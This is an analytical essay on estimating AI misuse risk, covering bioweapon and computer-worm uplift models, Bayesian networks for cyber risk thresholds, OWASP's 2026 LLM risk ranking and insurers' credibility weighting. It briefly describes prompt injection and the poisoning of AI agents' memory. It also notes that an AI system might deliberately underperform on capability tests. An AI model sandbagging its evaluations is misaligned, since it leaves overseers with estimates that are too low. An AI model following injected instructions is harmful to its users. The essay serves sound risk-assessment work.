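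Righetti then assumes that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. This raises the yearly probability to 1.0%, or once a century. Righetti puts the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. Since the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, this implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. A reader who thinks that is ten times too high can divide the expected deaths and their dollar value by ten and keep the rest of the model. The risk would be higher if AI also helped to discover new viruses, and could be much lower with safeguards.

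The first assumption is close to something researchers have measured. In the Active Site trial, AI did not raise the share of beginners who finished the core laboratory tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This is evidence against a ten-point gain from mid-2025 models on those tasks, which fall short of making a whole virus. It provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

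Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates of yearly deaths were similar to Righetti's, but every estimate was very uncertain. Righetti summarises the reviews by taking the median of the reviewers' low, middle and high estimates. This shows a typical reviewer's uncertainty but not how much the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also saw the finished model, which may have drawn their estimates towards it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same risk with the experts who reviewed SaferAI's baselines.

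The estimates are similar to the 0.3% and 1.5% that the 2025 biological risk panel gave for its own scenario. But the two sets of estimates are for different events, and their agreement is weaker support than it looks because Righetti also co-wrote the panel study.

GovAI's second model covers computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti consider worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. They conclude that the main obstacle is writing what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker extensive control. The model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage.

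Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits, the extra damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. They also ran a small survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters. When respondents assumed that this ability was widely available, their median probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. At least half of that total must therefore come from AI, so the respondents' estimate of the extra damage is probably at or above the top of Halstead and Righetti's range.

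The respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most. This makes the model less useful to a government, which needs to know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is. Halstead and Righetti draw the more modest conclusion that AI companies should test for this ability and consider safeguards if it appears.

### Berkeley's Bayesian networks

SaferAI and GovAI each model a particular scenario as a chain of events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, instead proposes using Bayesian networks to map the causes that several attacks share. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

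In another invented example, a new AI system has an even chance of being good at deception. If it is, 10% of people click on its phishing emails and its malicious software evades detection 50% of the time. If it isn't, the figures are 4% and 10%. The average click rate is 7% and the average evasion rate is 30%, so a model that treats the steps as independent gives a success rate of 2.1%. A Bayesian network calculates the success rate for each possibility and weights it by its probability, which gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.4%, or 2.7%.

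Test results can also update the network. Suppose systems that are good at deception pass a test 90% of the time and others pass 30% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the system is good at deception from 50% to 75%, and the estimated success rate from 2.7% to about 3.9%. The network can also include a better spam filter as another variable that affects the click rate.

The Berkeley researchers want such networks to support risk thresholds, levels of risk at which a company or government must act, for instance by pausing a release. In a case study, they break AI-assisted phishing down into variables such as how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their victims, how much of the work attackers automate and how defenders respond. They do not propose a definitive threshold.

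SaferAI's models are technically also Bayesian networks, but simpler. Each step depends only on the step before it and on the benchmark score. That is enough to calculate an attack's overall chance of success, but not to work out how failure at one step changes the odds at another. The Berkeley approach can do more, but it needs many more probabilities, and experts supply most of them. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

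### Linked factors and long chains

Most current models treat their factors as largely independent. Jackson and colleagues say in the workshop paper that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If the four inputs in the insurer's example are all low, all middle or all high together, the chance of losing more than $10 million rises from 12% to 33%, and the average loss rises from $5.25 million to $18.7 million. That is an extreme case, but the estimates for each input are unchanged.

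SaferAI's researchers answer that their models capture part of the link, because experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and the benchmark score affects every step. They concede that the models ignore other links. For example, easier attacks are likely to attract more attackers. But to model every link, experts would have to estimate its strength for each pair of factors, and there are ten pairs among five factors and 45 among ten. According to the workshop paper, the uncertainty in those new estimates could outweigh the benefit. A compromise is to model only the few links that would affect the result most.

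Every scenario in SaferAI's risk models depends on tests of what an AI system can do. If testers fail to bring out the system's full capabilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, all of the models' estimates would be too low at once, and adding more scenarios would not help.

Shared errors also compound when the steps in a chain are multiplied. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of ten steps by a fifth, the product is 1.2^10, or about six times too high. If they overestimate five steps and underestimate the other five by the same factor, the errors cancel. Breaking a risk into parts therefore helps most when the errors are unrelated. Murray and colleagues rely on errors cancelling in their comparisons, but this works only for errors in the baseline. If experts overestimate what AI adds at every step, the error affects the estimate with AI but not the baseline,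 so it remains in the ratio.

### What test scores leave out

Workshop participants broadly agreed that benchmarks show whether an ability exists but are much weaker evidence of how often criminals will use it or what harm they will do. The benchmark evidence is weakest for phishing. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion, yet AI raised the estimated risk most in the amateur phishing scenario. That estimate depends mostly on what the simulated experts believed about AI's ability to write emails, and little on the benchmark scores.

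SaferAI defends benchmarks on the grounds that they can be applied to systems that don't exist yet. A laboratory trial measures only current systems, and no one can run a realistic trial of state hackers attacking a weapons contractor. SaferAI also asks its experts to consider what else a system could do if it could solve a given task. That is sensible, but it makes the resulting estimate an expert judgment informed by the score rather than a measurement.

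The models also assume that attackers can use everything the AI system can do, and they leave out improvements in defence. Both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues justify the first by pointing out that people still find ways around AI companies' safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. If AI tripled losses from attackers with full access, but only one in five attackers had it, losses would rise by 40%, not 200%. The reason given for leaving out improvements in defence is that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

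Two other choices lower the estimates. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the workshop's participants thought that many models of this kind amount to lower bounds. Murray and colleagues also think their estimates probably understate rare, enormous losses, because they ask experts about averages and few people can judge an extreme case by intuition. A lower bound can help decide which defence to fund first, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

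### A baseline that is disappearing

Uplift is a comparison with a world without AI, and new data on such a world is getting harder to collect. Murray and colleagues drew most of their baseline data from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely. As late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench. Newer records increasingly include incidents in which AI helped, and investigators often can't tell which ones.

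Suppose losses would be $100 million without AI, but AI has already raised them to $130 million in an analyst's baseline year. If losses later reach $200 million, the analyst will conclude that AI has increased them by 54%, when it has doubled them. Older data avoid this problem but miss changes in crime unrelated to AI. Ransom payments, for instance, can swing widely from year to year.

According to the workshop paper, the only reliable baseline may eventually be a trial in which some recruited participants work without AI. Such trials can measure a step in an attack but not how many people would attempt the attack, so that number would still depend on judgment.

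### Checking the models against events

SaferAI tested its review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer read the model closely and knew the field, but it covers only one person. A reviewer can also catch a false baseline figure by knowing the real one, whereas no one has real figures for what future AI will add.

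No record of AI catastrophes exists to test the models against, so the workshop paper describes partial checks. One is to vary each input and see how much the estimate changes, which shows where better evidence would help but not whether the model is right. Another is to compare the model's estimates for single steps with the results of randomised trials before adding those results to the model. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions of such trials in advance, which would be the most convincing of these checks.

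Their ransomware model predicts that the number of attacks per gang in which data is both stolen and encrypted will rise substantially once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks. Security companies could check this prediction, but the result may be hard to interpret. The Cl0p gang, for example, used to do both and now often only steals data, so this kind of attack could become rarer even if AI makes the gangs more productive. Because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time, it is hard to tell which of them caused a rise or fall. Even so, flat losses would be strong evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold increase.

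Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters do this, and give more weight to the models with better track records. AI risk models have no track records yet, so an analyst can only weight them equally or by judgment. Agreement between the models may still be informative. Two models can give very different estimates of yearly losses and both rank DNA screening, say, above another measure for preventing harm. But models that share experts, benchmarks or baseline data can also agree because they share mistakes.

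## Comparing an expert vote with incident data, and how to weight them

Hybrid models such as SaferAI's mostly use data for some steps of an attack and expert judgment for others. When both bear on the same question, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. The people who compile a widely used list of security risks had to make that decision in 2026.

### The vote and the records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks so that developers know what to defend against first. Its latest list for software built on language models is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, and this one also used incident records. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who belong to the list's working group, compare the two sources in *Incident-Data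 Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

Hundreds of people contributed to the published document, but only about 29 practitioners answered the survey behind the ranking. They scored 20 candidate risks for importance, and their median scores determined the experts' ranking. Ten of the risks were on the previous list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group counts under one of the ten.

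For the other ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Of these, 6,297 (95%) came from public databases of software flaws, including the CVE list. An advisory in these databases shows that a product had a flaw, not that anyone used it to do harm. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, an incident database that draws on the news.

### Correcting for labelling errors

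Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks. A reviewer checked samples by hand to see how often the labels were right. Lambros and Wilson then estimated each category's precision (the share of records assigned to it that belong there) and recall (the share of records belonging there that the models found).

In its simplest form, the correction is:

true count ≈ labelled count × precision / recall

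If the models put 100 records in a category, half of them belong there (a precision of 0.5), and those 50 are only a quarter of all the records that belong there (a recall of 0.25), the true count is about 100 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 200. Precision ran from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the indexes that models use to look up documents. Because precision and recall are themselves uncertain, Lambros and Wilson simulated thousands of plausible values and ranked the risks each time, which gave a range of possible ranks for each risk.

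The correction is weakest for the news records. All 323 hand checks of precision used software records, so for the news records the model treats every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 16 of the 20 risks, it also has no direct measurement of recall on news records and assumes about 1%. In the simple formula, that assumption multiplies the number of genuine records by about 100.

The answer key is also not fully independent of the models it is supposed to test. One reviewer labelled all 1,200 records, first without seeing the models' votes and then again after seeing them. The reviewer disagreed with the models on 75% of the records the first time and 46% (553 records) the second. At least 347 labels therefore changed to match the models', though some of those changes will have corrected real mistakes.

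### How closely the two rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two sets of ratings match with how often they would match by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that.

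If two people each sort 15 risks into a top, a middle and a bottom five, they would put about five risks in the same group by chance. If they match on seven, kappa is (7/15 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 0.20.

The OWASP comparison also gave a weighted kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), which counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Lambros and Wilson conclude that the agreement is weak, but the interval also allows fairly good agreement or none at all. They could compare only 17 of the 20 risks, because the records for the other three came almost entirely from one kind of source. The ranks of those 17 are also very uncertain, so the comparison cannot settle how closely the expert vote and the incident data agree.

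### The largest disagreements

The two rankings differ most on five risks. The table gives the middle estimate of each rank, with its likely range in brackets.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Poisoning an AI agent's memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through an agent's connections to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
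| Deliberate abuse of models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges in its published list that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if the ranking used only raw incident data. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones appear in a public database.

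That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any low count. Practitioners could equally be overrating a famous attack that has headed the list for three years. Lambros and Wilson mention that voters may be influenced by recent news and by the previous year's order. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of attempted attacks, including failed ones, which the databases do not have. Both rankings may also be right, since an attack can rarely succeed and still be very important to defend against.

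The two attacks on AI agents are new. In one, an attacker plants false information in the memory an agent keeps between tasks. In the other, the attacker exploits the interface through which an agent uses outside software. Experts can recognise a danger before anyone has reported many cases, but they can also overrate it because it is new. Counting these attacks over the next few years would show whether the voters saw the danger early or overrated it.

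Misinformation ranks high in the incident data largely because AIAAIC has many stories about deepfakes and AI-generated falsehoods. The categories also overlap, so a deepfake video that spreads a political lie could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of a model, or as the use of images to get around safety filters. If misinformation is one of the 16 risks with an assumed recall of 1%, that assumption may explain much of its high rank.

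Deliberate abuse of models is the closest of the 20 risks to AI misuse as a whole. Lambros and Wilson suggest that voters ranked it 17th because most cases involve harm done with an AI system, not a weakness in one. A developer securing a chatbot can reasonably consider a criminal's deepfake outside their responsibility. The low rank is therefore not evidence that experts think misuse is unlikely.

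The incident rank for deliberate abuse is not reliable evidence either. The category has 863 incidents, but only 342 records in the collection came from AIAAIC. Unless the 863 already includes a correction, at least 521 of them must have come from the software databases, which would not normally cover deepfakes and propaganda. The label may cover genuine reports of malicious tools, or the models may have misclassified ordinary software flaws.

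### What the comparison cannot test

In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement, co-founder Steve Wilson described the exercise as "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents". This test has three large gaps. The vote measured importance, which combines how often something happens with how much damage it does, while the records measure only how often something was reported. Most of the records are software advisories, so the comparison has little to do with fraud or weapons. Nobody has scored either ranking against later events, so when the two disagree, we cannot tell which one is wrong.

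Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust based on two further checks. They had four language models relabel a set of records, and none did better than the procedure behind the original ranking, though three of the four had also taken part in the original labelling. They also compared the order of the original counts with the order in the reviewer's answer key and found a correlation of 0.918. These checks suggest that the incident ranking does not depend much on which model reads the records, but they do not show that the experts are right.

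A better test would be to fix both rankings now and compare them with what happens in 2027. The outcome data would have to come from other sources, such as insurance claims or companies' security logs, because next year's entries in the incident databases would have the same gaps as this year's and would favour the incident ranking.

### Three quarters to the vote

The project first puts the vote and the incident data on a common scale, scoring each risk by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average. It then gives the vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data 0.25. Suppose one risk scores 1.5 in the vote and −0.5 in the data, and another scores the reverse. The first risk's combined score is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 1.0, and the second's is 0. With equal weights, both would score 0.5.

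The project's leaders chose these weights by judgment. According to the security company ReversingLabs, they told readers that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective opinion. They said a one-quarter weight on the data is enough to move a risk up or down a tier when the gap between the data and the vote is wide. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data but rose only from ninth to seventh on the published list.

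For some risks, the weights made no difference. The working group left the six new candidates, including deliberate abuse and memory poisoning, off the published list of ten, although voters had ranked memory poisoning fourth. For the three risks where it could not compare the vote with incident data, it used the vote alone.

For the remaining risks, the weight is the same whether a category has hundreds of well-labelled records or a handful of doubtful ones, and the method does not raise it as better data arrives. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006), a paper on bank losses, calls such weights ad hoc and recommends a method related to one that insurers use, in which the amount of data determines its weight.

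### How insurers weight their data

Insurers constantly have to combine a short record with a broader estimate. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of accident insurance for carpenters. The current rate is $10 per $100 of payroll, but recent claims suggest $5. Credibility theory sets the new rate between the two:

estimate = Z × recent record + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate

Z is the credibility of the record, a number from 0 to 1. If it is 0.2, the new rate is $9. The standard formula for Z, as the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains, is

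Z = n / (n + K)

where n is the number of years of data. K is the average year-to-year variance in one customer's claims, divided by the variance between different customers' true averages. Noisy claims make K larger, so the record counts for less. Large differences between customers make K smaller, because the group average is then a poor guide to any one of them. If exposure varies, the number of units exposed replaces the number of years, so a firm with 50 lorries earns credibility faster than one with five.

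The earlier estimate in this formula usually comes from data on similar customers. Shevchenko and Wüthrich use an expert's estimate instead, which makes the method relevant to AI misuse.

### Deriving the weight for incident counts

Suppose incidents occur independently at an unknown average rate of λ a year. The number in any year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of x incidents is λˣe^(−λ)/x!. The expert's uncertainty about λ takes the form of a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers whose height is proportional to

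λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Its average, α/β, is the expert's best estimate, and its variance is α/β². Now suppose that n years of records show S incidents in total. The probability of those records, for a given λ, is proportional to

λ^S × e^(−nλ)

Bayes' theorem says to multiply the two expressions, which gives

λ^(α+S−1) × e^(−(β+n)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with α + S in place of α and β + n in place of β. The new estimate is its average, (α + S) / (β + n). An expert's estimate therefore counts as though the expert had already seen α incidents in β years. Rearranging the average gives

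new estimate = [n / (n + β)] × (S / n) + [β / (n + β)] × (α / β)

The first term is the recorded average multiplied by its weight, which is the insurers' Z with K equal to β. The second is the expert's estimate multiplied by the remaining weight.

Take an expert who expects 2 incidents a year and whose opinion is worth 4 years of data. Then β is 4 and α is 8. If 6 incidents occur in the first year, the new estimate is (8 + 6) / (4 + 1), or 2.8. The data have a weight of 1/5, and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 also comes to 2.8. If the records keep showing 6 a year, the estimate moves towards them:

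| Years of data | Weight on data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 5.6 |

If OWASP's 0.25 were a credibility weight based on one year of records, it would rise to 0.4 after two years and 0.5 after three. But the project could not calculate such a weight from its survey, because respondents scored importance and did not estimate how many incidents to expect.

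### How many years is an expert worth?

β depends on how sure the expert is, and equals the mean of the gamma distribution divided by its variance. In the example, the variance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the expert is roughly two-thirds sure that the true rate lies between 1.3 and 2.7. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest asking the expert for a best estimate and a range that has a two-thirds chance of containing the true rate.

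If an expert's range is half as wide, the variance is a quarter as large, so the opinion counts as 16 years of data instead of 4. Six incidents in the first year would then raise the estimate only to 2.2. Experts tend to be overconfident, so their stated ranges will often give their opinions too much weight. Test questions like those in Cooke's method could show how far to widen the ranges.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but one gang or one popular tool can cause a series of them. Six related frauds are much weaker evidence of a higher rate than six separate ones. If the variance of the yearly count is three times what a Poisson distribution implies, K rises from 4 to 12, the weight on the first year's data falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the estimate becomes 2.3.

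The expert's estimate is most useful when the incident record is short. Shevchenko and Wüthrich describe a risk that occurs once a century on average, at a bank that started keeping records two years ago and has already had one such event. From its record alone, the bank would estimate one event every two years. If an expert's estimate of one event in 100 years counts as 100 years of data, the combined estimate is two events in 102 years, or one in 51 years. That is still about twice the true rate, but much closer to it than the estimate from the record alone.

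They also simulated 15 years of losses at a true rate of 0.6 a year, with an expert who had guessed 0.5. The first four years happened to have no losses, so the estimate from the record alone was zero, while the combined estimate was about 0.3. By the eighth year the two estimates were close. The simulation shows that the method can correct a slightly mistaken expert. But it assumes that the bank records every loss and that the rate never changes, and neither assumption holds for AI misuse.

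### When reports are biased

Suppose the expert is right that there are 2 incidents a year, but only half of them are reported, so the records show 1 a year. After four years the combined estimate is (8 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 1.5, and after 36 years it is 1.1. As data accumulates, the estimate moves further from the true rate and the range around it narrows. After 36 years, the formula implies that the true rate almost certainly lies between about 0.8 and 1.4, which excludes 2.

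Fixed weights of 0.75 on the expert and 0.25 on the data would give 1.75 in every year, which is better. They do worse when the records are complete and the expert is wrong. If the true rate is 6 and the expert says 2, fixed weights give 3 however long the record is, while credibility weights reach 5.6 after 36 years. The choice therefore depends on whether the main problem with the data is scarcity or bias.

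The main problem with OWASP's incident data is probably bias. The collection has thousands of records, so noise is a minor concern for the larger categories, and the stated worry about one noisy year is not the best reason to give the data a low weight. The FBI's complaints that mention AI have a similar problem. There are so many that an insurer's formula would give the count nearly all the weight, however unreliable the AI tags are.

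If the share of incidents that get reported is known, the formula can allow for it. When r is that share, n years of records count as only r × n years, and the estimate becomes

(α + S) / (β + r × n)

With r at one half, the four years in the example give (8 + 4) / (4 + 2), which equals the correct rate of 2. But the counts alone cannot determine r, because 2 incidents a year with half reported produce the same count on average as 1 a year with all reported. The value of r has to come from a separate source, such as a survey of victims, or from another expert guess. The OWASP correction accounts for records that the models misfiled, but not for incidents that never reached a database.

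### When the rate is changing

The formula also treats every year as equally informative. Suppose the same expert's estimate of 2 incidents a year was correct at first, but the rate then doubled annually, so the recorded counts for the next three years are 4, 8 and 16. The combined estimate after the third year is (8 + 28) / (4 + 3), or 5.1, although the current rate is 16.

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight, as *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) does for commercial insurance. If everything learned earlier, including the expert's opinion, loses half its weight each year, the estimate in the example rises to 9.8. That still lags behind, and discounting old evidence makes the estimate less stable when the rate is steady. If the rate is growing steeply, the model has to include that growth. Shevchenko and Wüthrich allow experts to revise the estimate when circumstances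 change, which is useful if a new AI model makes last year's record obsolete, but the revision is a new forecast with the same weaknesses as the first.

A count can also rise because exposure or reporting has changed, as happens in incident databases, and the formula would treat any such rise as a higher rate of misuse. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) gives a similar warning about insurance claims.

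Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. Even with that much driving, each city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the rest of the weight went to records from the other cities. Jang argues that every software release changes the risk abruptly, and adds a separate term to the model for each version. A model of AI misuse could include a similar term for each generation of AI models, but misuse records seldom show which AI model a criminal used or how many attempts there were.
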